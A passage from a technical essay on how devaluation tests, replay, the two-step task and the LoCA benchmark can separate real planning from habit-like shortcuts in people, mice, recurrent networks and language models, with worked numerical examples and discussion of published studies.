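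Momennejad and colleagues dealt with this problem in a second experiment by adding a change that involves only rewards but still makes the stored predictions misleading. They called it policy revaluation. It works because M depends on what the agent usually does. Suppose the left path ends in a second fork, where the agent can take an apple worth 1 or a nut worth 0.6, and the right path leads to a berry worth 0.5. A trained agent always goes left and takes the apple, so its stored prediction for going left contains one apple and no nuts. When the apple becomes worthless, the two methods give different values for going left:

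successor representation: 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0

planning: max(0, 0.6) = 0.6

The agent with the successor representation switches to the berry, while the planner keeps going left and takes the nut. An experimenter who recorded only the choice at the first fork would find a large devaluation effect in the agent that cannot plan and none in the planner.

The human version used a rise in value. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and a large new reward appeared behind a door they had learned not to choose. They discovered it when they started in the room with that door. Of the 115 people recruited, 88 remained in the analysis. Fewer of them switched their first choice after this change than after an ordinary reward revaluation (p < 0.01), and about as many switched as after a route change (p = 0.58). Slow learning about routes cannot explain the lower rate of switching, because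 the routes had stayed the same.

### Route revaluation as a control

The experimenter needs at least four copies of the fruit agent. One learns that apples are worthless. Another learns, from walks that start beyond the fork, that each route now leads to the other's fruit. Each of these two has a sham control, which gets the same amount of experience with nothing changed. The fruits must differ in value before the route swap, or the agent has no reason to change direction.

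An agent that passes the reward test and fails the route test may be using a successor representation, or it may not have learned the swap. The experimenter can check this by placing the agent on each path and letting it either continue or leave for a fixed reward of 0.5, provided it had this option in training. If it continues on the path that now leads to the berry and leaves the other, it has learned where each path leads. A wrong turn at the fork then means that the agent did not use this knowledge when choosing between the paths.

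Passing both tests does not establish full planning either. Russek and colleagues also simulated an agent that stores single steps and recalculates M from them before each choice, assuming it will keep behaving as it has in the past. This agent found its way around the barrier but failed when a larger reward appeared in a part of the maze it had learned to walk away from, because it never predicted going there. A policy revaluation test is therefore worth adding to show that an agent reconsiders its later choices as well as its next one.

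### Replay before the test

An agent that chooses using only stored action values can also pass if it has time to revise them. In 1990 Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, an architecture in which an agent learns from real experience and, in between, from remembered or simulated experience. Kool, Cushman and Gershman explain in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that such an agent can choose as quickly as a model-free learner without needing more real experience, as long as it has spare time.

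Suppose the agent starts on the left path a few times and finds a worthless apple at the end, so that the stored value V of being on that path falls to 0. The value of going left at the fork is still 1. The agent now replays an old memory of going left at the fork and arriving on the path, and applies the usual update:

Q(left) ← Q(left) + η × [0 + V(left path) − Q(left)]

The 0 is the reward for stepping onto the path. With a learning rate of 0.1, each replay removes a tenth of the remaining value, so Q(left) falls to 0.35 after 10 replays and to 0.005 after 50. If the berry is still worth 1 and the agent uses softmax at a temperature of 0.25, its preference for the berry (S) rises from 0.50 to 0.93 after 10 replays and to 0.98 after 50. At test, the agent only has to compare two stored numbers.

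The order of replay matters on longer routes. Suppose a route has ten steps and the learning rate is 1. If the agent replays the steps from last to first, the lowered value reaches the start in ten replays. If it replays them from first to last, each pass moves the change back by only one step, so the value at the start does not change until the 91st replay. Two agents with the same memories and nearly the same amount of replay could therefore give opposite results.

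Russek and colleagues compared plain Dyna with a combined agent that uses replay to update a successor representation. With enough replay, both passed the reward, route and policy tests; in the policy test, the combined agent drew 10,000 samples from memory. With too little replay, plain Dyna failed all three tests, but the combined agent still passed the reward test.

### Evidence for replay in people

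Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, devised a task in which replay, but not correct planning, changes a person's choice. Participants first learned that action A led to one screen and action B to another. Next, they chose between A and B for small rewards, and A gave the larger one. In the third phase, they started directly on the later screens, and B's screen gave a far larger reward than A's. In the last phase, they chose between A and B again, knowing that only the immediate reward for this choice would count.

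A planner should stay with A, since the later screens no longer matter. A model-free learner should also stay with A, because it never experienced B followed by the large reward. A Dyna learner should shift to B, because replay during the third phase raises B's stored value, and that value cannot be adjusted to the shorter task.

In their summary of the four experiments, Kool and colleagues report that participants did shift towards B. A demanding second task during the third phase reduced the shift, but adding trials to that phase, or a short rest before the last phase, restored much of it. The same kind of distraction during the final choices had no effect.

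Someone who misunderstood the instructions and planned two steps ahead would also have shifted to B, but they would have been planning during the final phase, when distraction made no difference. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested Dyna only against the most obvious versions of the alternatives.

*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018) reports similar evidence from brain scans of 24 people who played thieves looking for money in buildings. After learning a two-step route, participants practised only the second step, with three 30-second rests. In half of the games, the best-paying option at that step had changed. The picture for the first step was a face and those for the second were scenes, or the other way round. This let the researchers look for signs of the first step in brain activity during the rests,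 even though participants no longer saw its picture.

In games with a change, people who showed more of this activity were more likely to revise their first choice later (rank correlation 0.54, p = 0.007). In games without a change, the correlation was not significant (−0.13), and the two correlations differed (p = 0.023). The group was small, though, and the method detects a category of picture, not a particular memory. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* reports a more specific result, that people who had learned of a reward change before a rest replayed the moves they later chose (p = 0.02). Neither study manipulated replay. The distraction and rest experiments are better evidence that what happens before the test affects the choice.

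Momennejad and colleagues count offline replay as support for planning, and one could reasonably call it planning done early. But its timing matters when interpreting a test, because an agent that relies on replay cannot respond to information that arrives just before it chooses.

### Replay in artificial agents

Many artificial agents routinely train on replayed experience. The simulated robot in *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) stores its experience and, after every ten steps, trains on 40 remembered sequences of 60 steps each. In a devaluation phase of 1,000 steps, an agent with this schedule would train on up to 240,000 remembered steps. Many of them would probably come from the original training and include the choice that the experimenter is about to test. The devaluation phase may therefore retrain the agent's choice at the fork, even if the experimenter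 believes that the agent has learned only about apples.

Replay doesn't always help the agent adapt, since memories that include the apple's old reward can preserve its outdated value. Either way, the experimenter should control the amount of replay. One devalued copy can go straight to the test after its experience with apples, with replay switched off throughout. Another can have the same experience, then a period of replay without new experience before the test. If only the second copy prefers the berry, replay produced the effect. Two sham copies, one with replay and one without, show whether extra training alone changes the preference.

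The experimenter can also delete every trip through the fork from one copy's memory and an equal number of unrelated trips from the other's. Both copies then train on the same number of remembered steps, but the first has no memory that connects the fork with the apple. This copy might forget how to behave at the fork, so it needs a sham partner with the same deletion.

### Goals supplied as an input

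Some agents receive their goal as part of their input. A goal-conditioned policy gives the probability of each action, P(a | s, g), for each combination of situation s and goal g. During training, the designer sets a different goal in each episode and rewards the agent for reaching it. For the agent at the fork, the trained policy may amount to two entries, left for the goal "apple" and right for the goal "berry".

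If the experimenter devalues the apple by changing the goal from "apple" to "berry", the agent goes right immediately. This shows that the policy responds to its goal input. It does not show that the agent evaluated apples, because the experimenter did that and gave the agent the result. It also does not show that the agent looked ahead, because the agent had already learned a response to each goal.

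The opposite error, mistaking goal pursuit for habit, is just as easy to make. Suppose the experimenter leaves the goal set to "apple" and lets the agent find out that apples no longer bring reward. The agent keeps going left because its input still specifies apples as the goal. Han and colleagues distinguish a reward, which is a quantity to maximise, from a goal, which is a state to reach. A devaluation test changes the reward, and an agent built to pursue a goal may have no way to use that information.

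If another component of a larger system chooses the goal, the devaluation test should include that component. Kool and colleagues suggest that people may choose goals by stored value, based on what has been rewarding in similar situations, and plan only how to reach them. A system built this way could plan an efficient new route to an apple that no longer has any value.

An agent that takes a goal as input may still look ahead. Han and colleagues use one policy network for both habitual and goal-directed behaviour. The network acts on a small set of numbers that they call the agent's intention. In habitual mode, the agent draws these numbers at random, without reference to any goal. In goal-directed mode, it uses a learned model to predict future observations and chooses numbers whose predicted observations match the goal.

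Route revaluation can help distinguish a stored policy from search with a learned model. The experimenter keeps the goal fixed on "berry", swaps the paths, and lets the agent learn about the swap from experience beyond the fork. An agent whose policy has two stored entries will still go right. An agent that searches with a learned model could go left if its model has learned the swap and predicts far enough ahead.

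### Practice at responding to change

Varying the fruits' values during training makes it useful for the agent to learn which action leads to which fruit, but also gives it direct practice at devaluation tests.

Suppose a designer trains a network with an internal memory on thousands of episodes, each with new values for the apple and the berry. In each episode, the agent first tastes both and then comes to the fork, where left always leads to the apple. Training can produce a simple rule of going left if the last apple gave more reward than the last berry, and right otherwise. Researchers call this meta-learning, since the agent learns a procedure for adapting as well as particular actions. Jensen's recurrent network, trained on many two-option games, is an example.

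In the devaluation test, the agent tastes a worthless apple and a good berry, then goes right, toward the berry. The experimenter has frozen the weights, hidden the outcomes at the fork and counted only the first choice, so the agent cannot have relearned during the test. But it can make this choice without predicting where the left path leads if it has learned to go right whenever the berry's remembered value is higher than the apple's. A policy that reads the fruits' current prices from a display can learn the same rule, using prices instead of memories.

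If each path led to the same fruit throughout training, swapping the paths will expose a network that learned only which path to take for each order of the fruits' values. If the paths were also swapped during training, the network may have learned a rule that covers both arrangements. Two arrangements and two orders of value make only four cases, so a table with four entries will match a planner in all of them. An experimenter can make such a table less plausible by holding back some arrangements from training. For example, five fruits can be placed at the ends of five paths in 120 ways. The experimenter could train the agent on 100 of these arrangements, changing the fruits' values throughout, and test it on the other 20.

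If the network succeeds on the new arrangements, it isn't relying on a separate stored answer for each one. It may be working through the route step by step, or it may have found a shortcut that covers all 120 arrangements. The 20 test cases should use the same fruits, paths and displays as the training cases, so that only their combination is new and unfamiliar inputs don't cause a failure.

### Predictions for each method

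The table shows whether each method should pass on its first choice at the fork. We assume that the agent has learned the local change without passing through the fork and that the test gives no feedback. "Replay" means that the time between the change and the test is long enough for an agent that uses replay to finish updating. The first five rows apply the simulations by Russek and colleagues to the fruit example.

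| Method | Apple devalued, no replay | Apple devalued, replay | Routes swapped, no replay | Routes swapped, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Stored action values with Dyna | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Successor representation with Dyna | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
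| Planning at the time of choice | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Goal-conditioned policy with stored responses | Passes if the goal input changes | Same | Fails | Fails unless replay retrains the policy |
| Network trained on changing rewards | Passes if training included similar changes | Same | Passes only if training also varied the routes | Same |

An ordinary devaluation test corresponds to one of the two columns for the devalued apple, and several methods pass in each. The route swap without replay is the most informative single condition, because only the planner and a network with suitable practice should pass it.

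If the experimenter can't prevent replay, they can limit the time or computation available at the choice. Russek and colleagues point out that planning takes time and effort at the moment of choice, whereas an agent whose replay has already updated its successor representation can answer quickly from its table. If an artificial agent has a separate search procedure, the experimenter can switch it off at the test. A planner should then lose its preference for the berry, while an agent that relies on stored predictions should keep it.

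### Whether the successor representation counts as goal-directed

An agent with a successor representation seems to meet both of Dolan and Dayan's conditions for goal-directed action. It has learned that going left leads to the apple, which it stores as an entry in M, and its choice depends on what the apple is worth now. Russek and colleagues add that even learning M by trial and error is "arguably not really model-free", because M is itself a kind of long-run model of where actions lead.

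The opposing view is that the agent's knowledge of consequences is too rigid. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes behaviour based on this method as "not fully goal-directed", because it adapts poorly when routes or the best later choices change. Momennejad and colleagues wrote in 2017 of a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". On this view, the agent's prediction has become a habit, so it keeps expecting an apple at the end of the left path even after learning, in another situation, that a berry is there.

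The first view fits the definition of goal-directed action better. An agent that turns right because it expects a berry there is acting for the berry, even if its expectation is out of date, just as a person who drives to a shop that has moved is still trying to get to the shop. But the second view identifies a real limit on what the agent can do, and calling the agent "goal-directed" should not suggest that it can plan. A devaluation effect with good controls supports the claim that the apple's worth influences the choice, but the route test is needed to support the claim that the agent looks ahead.

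Devaluation can help answer the safety question of whether a means has become an end, even in an agent that never plans. Suppose an agent with a successor representation collects keys to open chests, and each key leads to one chest. The value of collecting a key is then R(key) + R(chest). Once chests are worthless, only R(key) is left. If R(key) is 0, the agent has no reason to go on collecting keys, but if it is 0.3, the agent will continue unless something better is available.

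Blocking the usual route to the keys is a less informative test for such an agent, although it should normally help to separate valuing keys from a habit of heading for them. If the agent learns about the closure only from positions beyond the starting point, its stored predictions will still lead it along the old route, however much it values keys. Its failure to find a detour would then be poor evidence that it does not value them.

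## Choice rules that imitate planning in the two-step task

A devaluation test gives the experimenter few informative choices, because a change is new to an agent only once. The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids this limit by revaluing something slightly in every round. An agent can play hundreds of rounds, and researchers use its choices to estimate how much it plans. However, several simple rules produce the pattern that researchers usually interpret as planning, and some planners do not produce it.

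### A small revaluation in every round

Suppose the agent at the fork plays many short rounds. The left path usually leads to an apple tree and the right path to a berry bush, but in a minority of rounds the chosen path leads to the other place, which is called a rare transition. When the agent arrives, it gets either a fruit or nothing. Apples and berries are worth the same, but the chance of finding fruit at each place changes over time, so the agent has to keep track of which place is better.

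In one round, the agent goes left, a rare transition takes it to the berry bush, and it finds a berry. The bush now looks better. A planner that knows the paths goes right in the next round, because the right path usually leads to the bush. A model-free learner credits the action it took, so it goes left again. If the bush had been empty, the planner would have had more reason to go left, and the model-free learner would have had less.

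| Last round | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, fruit | Tends to stay | Tends to stay |
| Common transition, no fruit | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, fruit | Tends to stay | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no fruit | Tends to switch | Tends to stay |

"Staying" means repeating the last choice at the fork. The usual sign of planning is the transition-by-outcome interaction, which measures how much the effect of finding fruit depends on the transition:

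interaction = [stay(common, fruit) − stay(common, none)] − [stay(rare, fruit) − stay(rare, none)]

Suppose each agent stays in 80% of rounds where the table predicts staying and in 30% of the other rounds. The planner's interaction is (0.8 − 0.3) − (0.3 − 0.8) = 1.0, and the model-free learner's is (0.8 − 0.3) − (0.8 − 0.3) = 0. People consistently show both an interaction and a general tendency to stay after a reward. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) explains that researchers usually take this to mean that people sometimes plan and sometimes act from habit.

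### A model-free learner that shows the interaction

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam and colleagues simulated agents whose methods they knew and checked whether the analysis identified those methods correctly. They used the original task and a reduced version. In the original, common transitions occur in 70% of rounds. The agent chooses between two actions at the second step, and the chance of reward for each action drifts between 0.25 and 0.75. In the reduced task, common transitions occur in 80% of rounds and there is no second choice. One place gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 rounds.

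The model-free agent stored one value for each first action and updated it only according to whether the round ended in reward. It had no access to the transition, yet it showed a clear interaction in the reduced task (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

The cause lies in what the agent had already learned when the round began. Suppose the apple tree is currently the better place, so left is the correct choice. A correct choice leads to a common transition and a fruit with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a wrong choice does so with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the agent chooses correctly in 75% of rounds, the share of correct choices among rounds of this kind is

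(0.75 × 0.64) / (0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.16) = 0.92

The same calculation gives 0.92 for rare transitions without fruit, but 0.43 for rare transitions with fruit and for common transitions without fruit. An agent that has just chosen correctly usually had a much higher stored value for that action, so it is likely to choose it again whatever the outcome. It therefore stays most often after the same results that would lead a planner to stay.

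The artefact also appears when reward probabilities drift and when they stay fixed at 0.8 and 0.2. It disappears when both places have a constant reward probability of 0.5, because neither choice is then correct. In the original task, Akam and colleagues found it was statistically significant but tiny (p = 0.01), and they do not think it affects existing studies of people.

Adding a predictor for whether the last choice was correct works well as a statistical correction. The analysis otherwise predicts whether the agent repeats its last choice from the outcome, the transition and their interaction. With the added predictor, the model-free agent's interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.67), while the planner's shrank by about a third but remained highly significant. When the chances of reward drifted, the predictor had to reflect how much better the correct choice was, not just whether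 the last choice was correct. The correction also needs more data, because the added predictor is correlated with the interaction.

With an artificial agent, an experimenter can avoid the artefact by letting the agent go left, making four copies before it sees the result, and giving each copy one of the four results in the table. The copies start from the same stored values, so any difference in their next choices must come from the result. The model-free agent would then show no interaction.

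### Imitators that survive the correction

Akam and colleagues also built two agents that show the interaction even after the correction. Neither predicts where a path leads.

The reward-as-cue agent treats the result of the last round as a signal for what to do next. It learns separate values for left and right after each of four results, using ordinary model-free learning, and ends up with a fixed rule:

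- fruit at the apple tree: go left
- no fruit at the apple tree: go right
- fruit at the berry bush: go right
- no fruit at the berry bush: go left

These are the planner's preferences from the earlier table, but the agent follows them as habits. The agent uses fruit as a signal, so it could keep following the rule even if fruit became worthless, as long as it could still see where fruit appeared.

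An analysis that includes several past rounds can distinguish this agent from a planner. The agent's choice depends only on the last round, whereas a planner's choice also depends on earlier rounds, with weight that gradually decreases for older rounds.

The two-step task can't reliably distinguish a planner from the latent-state agent. This agent assumes that one of the two places is currently better and estimates which from all the results so far. An apple at the tree is four times as likely if the tree is the better place (0.8 against 0.2), so the agent multiplies the odds for the tree by four when it finds one. It divides them by four when the tree is empty, and results at the bush have the opposite effect. The agent also allows for the chance that the places have just swapped. If it starts undecided and assumes a 2% chance of a swap per round, its confidence in the tree is 79% after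 one apple and 92% after two. It then applies a fixed rule, going left when the tree seems better and right when the bush does.

Like a planner, this agent draws on many past rounds. Akam and colleagues told the two apart by fitting both models to each agent's choices and finding that the agent's own model fitted best. But they simulated 100,000 rounds per agent, the differences in fit were small, and the candidates always included the true model. They warn that real data are scarcer and that a subject may mix several strategies.

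They also wrote the latent-state agent's final rule by hand, so the simulation does not show that an animal would learn it. They think this strategy probably doesn't explain most results in people, who usually play about 200 rounds and learn the structure of the task from instructions. An agent needs to experience many swaps before it can discover that the location of reward predicts the next good choice. Heavily trained animals and most artificial agents have had that experience.

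The latent-state agent arguably has a model, since it represents a hidden fact about the world. Akam and colleagues accept this and compare the agent's method to the successor representation. But the model covers only which place is better. If the paths changed, the agent would have no separate knowledge of them to use.

### Why a task in which planning pays also rewards imitation

Planning does not increase reward in the original task. When both agents' settings were tuned to maximize reward, the model-free agent received a reward in 0.558 of rounds and the planner in 0.557 (p = 0.91). Neither differed significantly from an agent that chose randomly at the first step and learned only at the second. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found the same across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness.

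An artificial agent trained by reward on the original task would therefore have little incentive to plan. If its choices looked model-free, that would be weak evidence that it could not plan when planning earned more reward.

Akam and colleagues designed the reduced task to provide that incentive. There the model-free agent earned a reward in 0.594 of rounds and the planner in 0.649 (p < 10⁻⁶). The benefit of choosing correctly at the fork is

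(P(common) − P(rare)) × (reward at the better place − reward at the worse place)

In the reduced task, the benefit of choosing correctly is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A correct choice earns 0.68 on average and a wrong one 0.32, so the planner must have chosen correctly in about 91% of rounds and the model-free agent in about 76%. In the original task, with typical reward probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, the benefit is only 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

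The larger gap between the two places also makes each result more informative. One result points to the better place with probability 0.8 in the reduced task, compared with 0.625 in this version of the original. An agent that follows the reward-as-cue rule therefore chooses correctly in about 80% of rounds and, allowing for the swaps, earns about 0.60.

| Agent | Share of rounds rewarded, reduced task | Interaction after the correction | Rounds that affect the next choice |
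|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.594 | No | Many |
| Reward-as-cue | About 0.60 | Yes | Only the last |
| Latent-state | Not significantly different from the planner | Yes | Many |
| Planner | 0.649 | Yes | Many |

An agent trained by reward can therefore earn as much reward as a planner without learning to plan. Widening the gap to encourage planning also increases the reward from rules that imitate planning and makes them easier to discover.

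Kool and colleagues later designed another version of the task in which planning increases reward, and people's choices looked more model-based than in the original. More planning is a reasonable explanation for people with little practice, but in an agent that has played a million rounds, the same change could come from a well-learned rule.

### Planners that look model-free

Conversely, a planner can be mistaken for a model-free learner if it chooses a whole sequence of actions at once. Suppose the agent must also choose at the second step whether to reach up or down for the fruit. It decides in advance to go left and reach up, and does both without checking where it has arrived. A rare transition takes it to the berry bush, and it finds a berry. It learns that "left, then up" worked and repeats the sequence, so it goes left again, as a model-free learner would.

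Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that planning over such sequences could explain all the apparently model-free behaviour in the task. Morris and Cushman point out that this explanation works only because every win in the original task looks the same. A participant who carries out a sequence automatically sees a picture of money at the end, and can learn that the sequence was rewarded without noting which place they passed through.

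Morris and Cushman replaced the simple win or loss with rewards ranging from −5 to 5. To keep track of end states by reward alone, a participant would now need 11 states and 44 transition probabilities. Remembering end states by the route that leads to them is much easier. With end states remembered this way, an agent that plans over sequences would no longer look model-free. In two experiments, people still showed the model-free pattern, but also clear signs of choosing sequences. Action sequences are therefore a confound, but they do not account for all the model-free behaviour.

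The same problem can arise in a language-model agent that writes a script containing both moves before seeing the result of the first. To prevent this, an experimenter can require a separate decision at each step, or remove the second choice as in the reduced task.

A planner can also look model-free if it has misunderstood the task. Suppose a participant takes the instructions to mean that the paths keep changing, so the latest transition best predicts the next one. After going left and finding a berry at the bush, they believe left now leads to the bush, so they go left again. If the bush was empty, they avoid left. Their choices match the model-free column of the table, even though they are planning correctly from a false belief.

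Simulations by Akam and colleagues support this explanation. Their planner normally used the true transition probabilities, but one version continually re-estimated them from experience. When this version relied mostly on the latest transition, the interaction between reward and transition became much smaller than their separate effects. Before interpreting a weak interaction as habit, an experimenter should ask people or language models where each path usually leads. A wrong answer can explain why a planner looks model-free, though a correct answer doesn't show that they use this knowledge when choosing.

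### Reversing the transitions

Akam and colleagues suggested occasionally reversing the transitions as well as the rewards, so that the left path sometimes leads mostly to the bush for a while. The correct choice then depends on two facts:

| | Left usually leads to the apple tree | Left usually leads to the berry bush |
|---|---|---|
| Apple tree is better | Left | Right |
| Berry bush is better | Right | Left |

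If the two arrangements are equally common, the rule "fruit at the apple tree, so go left" now leads to the better place only half the time. Both imitators fail in their original form, but a planner can update its knowledge of the paths and continue to plan.

In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) trained 17 mice on such a task and analysed about 230,000 rounds. By the end of blocks in which one choice was better, the mice chose it 68% of the time. They adapted somewhat faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards did (time constants of 17.6 and 22.7 rounds, p = 0.009). Mice behaved very differently in a version with fixed transitions, which suggests the two versions encourage different strategies.

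However, the usual sign of planning, an interaction between transition and outcome, no longer works in this task. A planner that is still learning the paths responds to the transition itself. If it goes left to reach the apple tree, arriving there strengthens its belief that left leads to the tree, and arriving at the bush weakens it. Common transitions should therefore encourage it to repeat its choice even without fruit, and they did so in the mice (p < 0.001). Simulated planners showed large effects of reward and transition and a smaller interaction. The mice showed no significant interaction (p = 0.79), so an experimenter using the standard analysis might have concluded that they did not plan.

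The best-fitting model of the mice combined planning with model-free learning, forgetting, and a tendency to repeat past choices. But the best of a set of candidate models may miss much of what an animal does. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks of only a few units to the choices of the same 17 mice. A four-unit network predicted those choices better than any of the classical models, which included planners, model-free learners and agents that infer hidden states. Such a network can also serve as a benchmark for artificial agents. If it predicts an agent's choices much better than the planning model does, the planning model leaves out something the agent is doing.

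Reversals do not rule out every fixed rule. Akam and colleagues noted in 2015 that reversals make a pure latent-state strategy much more complex, but with only two paths and two places, an agent can still learn to infer both hidden facts and store the correct action for each of the four combinations. As with the five fruits and five paths, the experimenter can guard against this by adding more combinations and holding some back from training.

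*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) used a version of the task with switching transitions and gave its artificial agent an input that showed which arrangement of transitions was active. This restored the classic patterns of planning and model-free choice. It also made a fixed rule possible again, because the agent could learn a table of eight responses, one for each combination of two arrangements and four results.

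### Recurrent networks trained on the task

Recurrent networks trained on many related problems are the artificial agents most likely to learn these imitations. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained one on a version of the two-step task, using a model-free algorithm to adjust its weights. Like Jensen's recurrent network, it received its last action and reward as inputs. Common transitions always had a probability of 0.8. One place gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping in each round.

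After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes of 100 rounds each. The network still adapted to swaps, using its internal memory. Its choices showed the planning pattern, and past rounds influenced them in much the same way as in rats. Wang and colleagues conclude that model-free training can produce model-based behaviour.

The analysis of past rounds rules out a simple reward-as-cue rule, but a latent-state agent would produce a similar pattern. The training also suited a latent-state strategy. The network played 10,000 episodes of 100 rounds, during which the rewards swapped about 25,000 times and the transitions stayed fixed. It therefore had many chances to learn that the location of reward predicts the next good choice, and it did not need to represent the paths separately.

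Wang and colleagues also examined the network's reward prediction errors, the differences between the rewards it predicted and received. These closely matched those of a simulated planner (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to the part specific to a model-free learner. But the simulated planner also inferred which place was currently better. A latent-state agent with the same beliefs would predict the same rewards, so this match does not show that the network looked ahead either.

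Wang and colleagues had reported similar behaviour in an earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They noted that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation could produce the same choices, and wrote that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

Later analyses of recurrent networks support that suspicion. *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (Ji-An and Mattar, 2022) compared networks trained on the task with several kinds of agent. Planners and latent-state agents both fitted the networks' choices well overall, but only the latent-state agents' round-by-round probabilities were consistent with the networks'. With more training, the networks moved closer to the latent-state solution.

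*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) reached a related conclusion with simpler problems. In one problem, only one of two options gave a reward, and the agent had to find out which. The recurrent agent performed about as well as a comparison agent that could not implement a learning algorithm. The paper concludes that the recurrent agent's memory held a belief about which problem it was facing.

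Reversing the transitions only at test would not show whether Wang and colleagues' network is a planner or a latent-state agent, because a planner that had learned to treat the transitions as permanent would fail too. The transitions also have to reverse during training.

### Language models

Researchers have also given the two-step task to language models as text. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) scored 35 models for "model-basedness". The larger proprietary models that could solve the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher. Across all the models, those with more parameters tended to score higher.

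The score came from 20 rounds with fixed transitions and measured only the effect of the last round, so it could not distinguish a planner from a model following the reward-as-cue rule. With common transitions in 70% of rounds, a game of this length has only about six rare transitions on average, and these rounds matter most. A language model may not have played a million rounds, as Wang and colleagues' network had, but it can work out a rule from the task description or recall one from published accounts of the task.

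Predicting human choices is even weaker evidence. Centaur's developers fine-tuned a language model on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and they propose it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave language models without this training information about the structure of the two-step task. These models' fit to human choices was comparable to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not significant. Different systems can therefore match the same choices, so the match does not show how any of them chose.

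An experimenter can learn more by editing the record of past rounds in the model's context. Using four versions of the record that differ only in the last result rules out differences in what the model had learned before that round. Changing an earlier result while keeping the last one fixed shows whether the model follows only the latest cue. The experimenter can then change the information about the paths to say that left usually leads to the bush, and adjust the recorded transitions to match. A model that uses the paths should now go right after finding an apple at the tree, while one that follows the old rule will still go left.

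## Planning agents that fail the test

A planning agent should stop working for an outcome once it has learned that the outcome is worth less. Many artificial agents that plan with a learned model of their environment keep working for it, so they look habitual if judged by behaviour alone. In some cases the model still predicts the old reward. In others it predicts the new reward, but the agent's choices don't reflect it.

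### A change that the agent meets in only one place

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced a revaluation test for artificial agents called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two goals, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either of them. In terms of the fruit example, an apple lies at one end of a field and a berry at the other. The apple is worth 4 at first, the berry is worth 2, and nothing else gives reward. Around the apple is a zone with a one-way entrance. An agent that enters the zone cannot leave it before the episode ends.

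In the first phase, the agent trains all over the field until its behaviour settles. In the second phase, the apple's reward falls to 1 and every episode starts inside the zone, so the agent learns about the lower reward without seeing the rest of the field. In the third phase, episodes can start anywhere. At regular intervals the experimenters pause all learning, place the agent about halfway between the goals, and record which one it reaches.

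The apple's loss of worth is local, but it changes the best choice almost everywhere. van Seijen and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. If the apple is a steps away and the berry b steps away, then

before the change, the apple is better if 4 × 0.97ᵃ > 2 × 0.97ᵇ, which means a − b < 22.8

after the change, the berry is better if 2 × 0.97ᵇ > 1 × 0.97ᵃ, which means b − a < 22.8

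Their field measured 25 by 4 squares, so the better goal switches from apple to berry for nearly every starting square.

The score is the agent's regret:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the share of episodes in test i in which the agent reaches the berry in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that heads for the berry in every episode of every test has a regret of 0.

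### Confounds that the design removes

The isolated second phase distinguishes planning from learning speed. The table compares agents trained from scratch on the new rewards with agents that first went through the two earlier phases.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | Regret after the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner (Sarsa) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Planner | 7.29 | 0 |
| Planner that learns its model a tenth as fast | 78.79 | 0 |
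| Planner that updates one stored value per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| The same, with ten times as many states to learn | 85.61 | 15.67 |

When both agents started from scratch, the slow planner did much worse than the model-free learner, and an experimenter could easily have concluded that it didn't plan. After the first two phases, the planner chose correctly right away because it had had enough time to learn its model and only needed to use it, while the model-free learner still had to relearn the route.

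The agent in the last row has a model, but it plans very little, and an irrelevant variable multiplies the number of states it has to handle. Its regret was slightly higher than the model-free learner's. A high regret therefore does not show that an agent has no model, even though a regret of 0 is good evidence that information about the apple spread to the rest of the field.

The design also removes several confounds described in earlier sections. The agent cannot relearn the route during the second phase, because it cannot leave the zone. In the experiments on the field, the agents did not explore at random during tests. The field looks the same throughout, because only the reward changes. Training the agent until its behaviour settles removes the influence of its initial values.

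*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) argues that the amount of retraining in the third phase is a poor measure of planning, since better exploration or a better representation can also reduce it. Their version of the test measures only whether the agent's average return approaches the best possible return in the second phase, while its training is still confined to the zone. They do not judge an agent that never learned the first task. They use the third phase to check whether the agent can learn at all. If it does badly even with access to the whole field, it may be unable to master the new task, or its designer may have set its learning rate or exploration to decrease over time.

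### Three similar planners, one of which adapts

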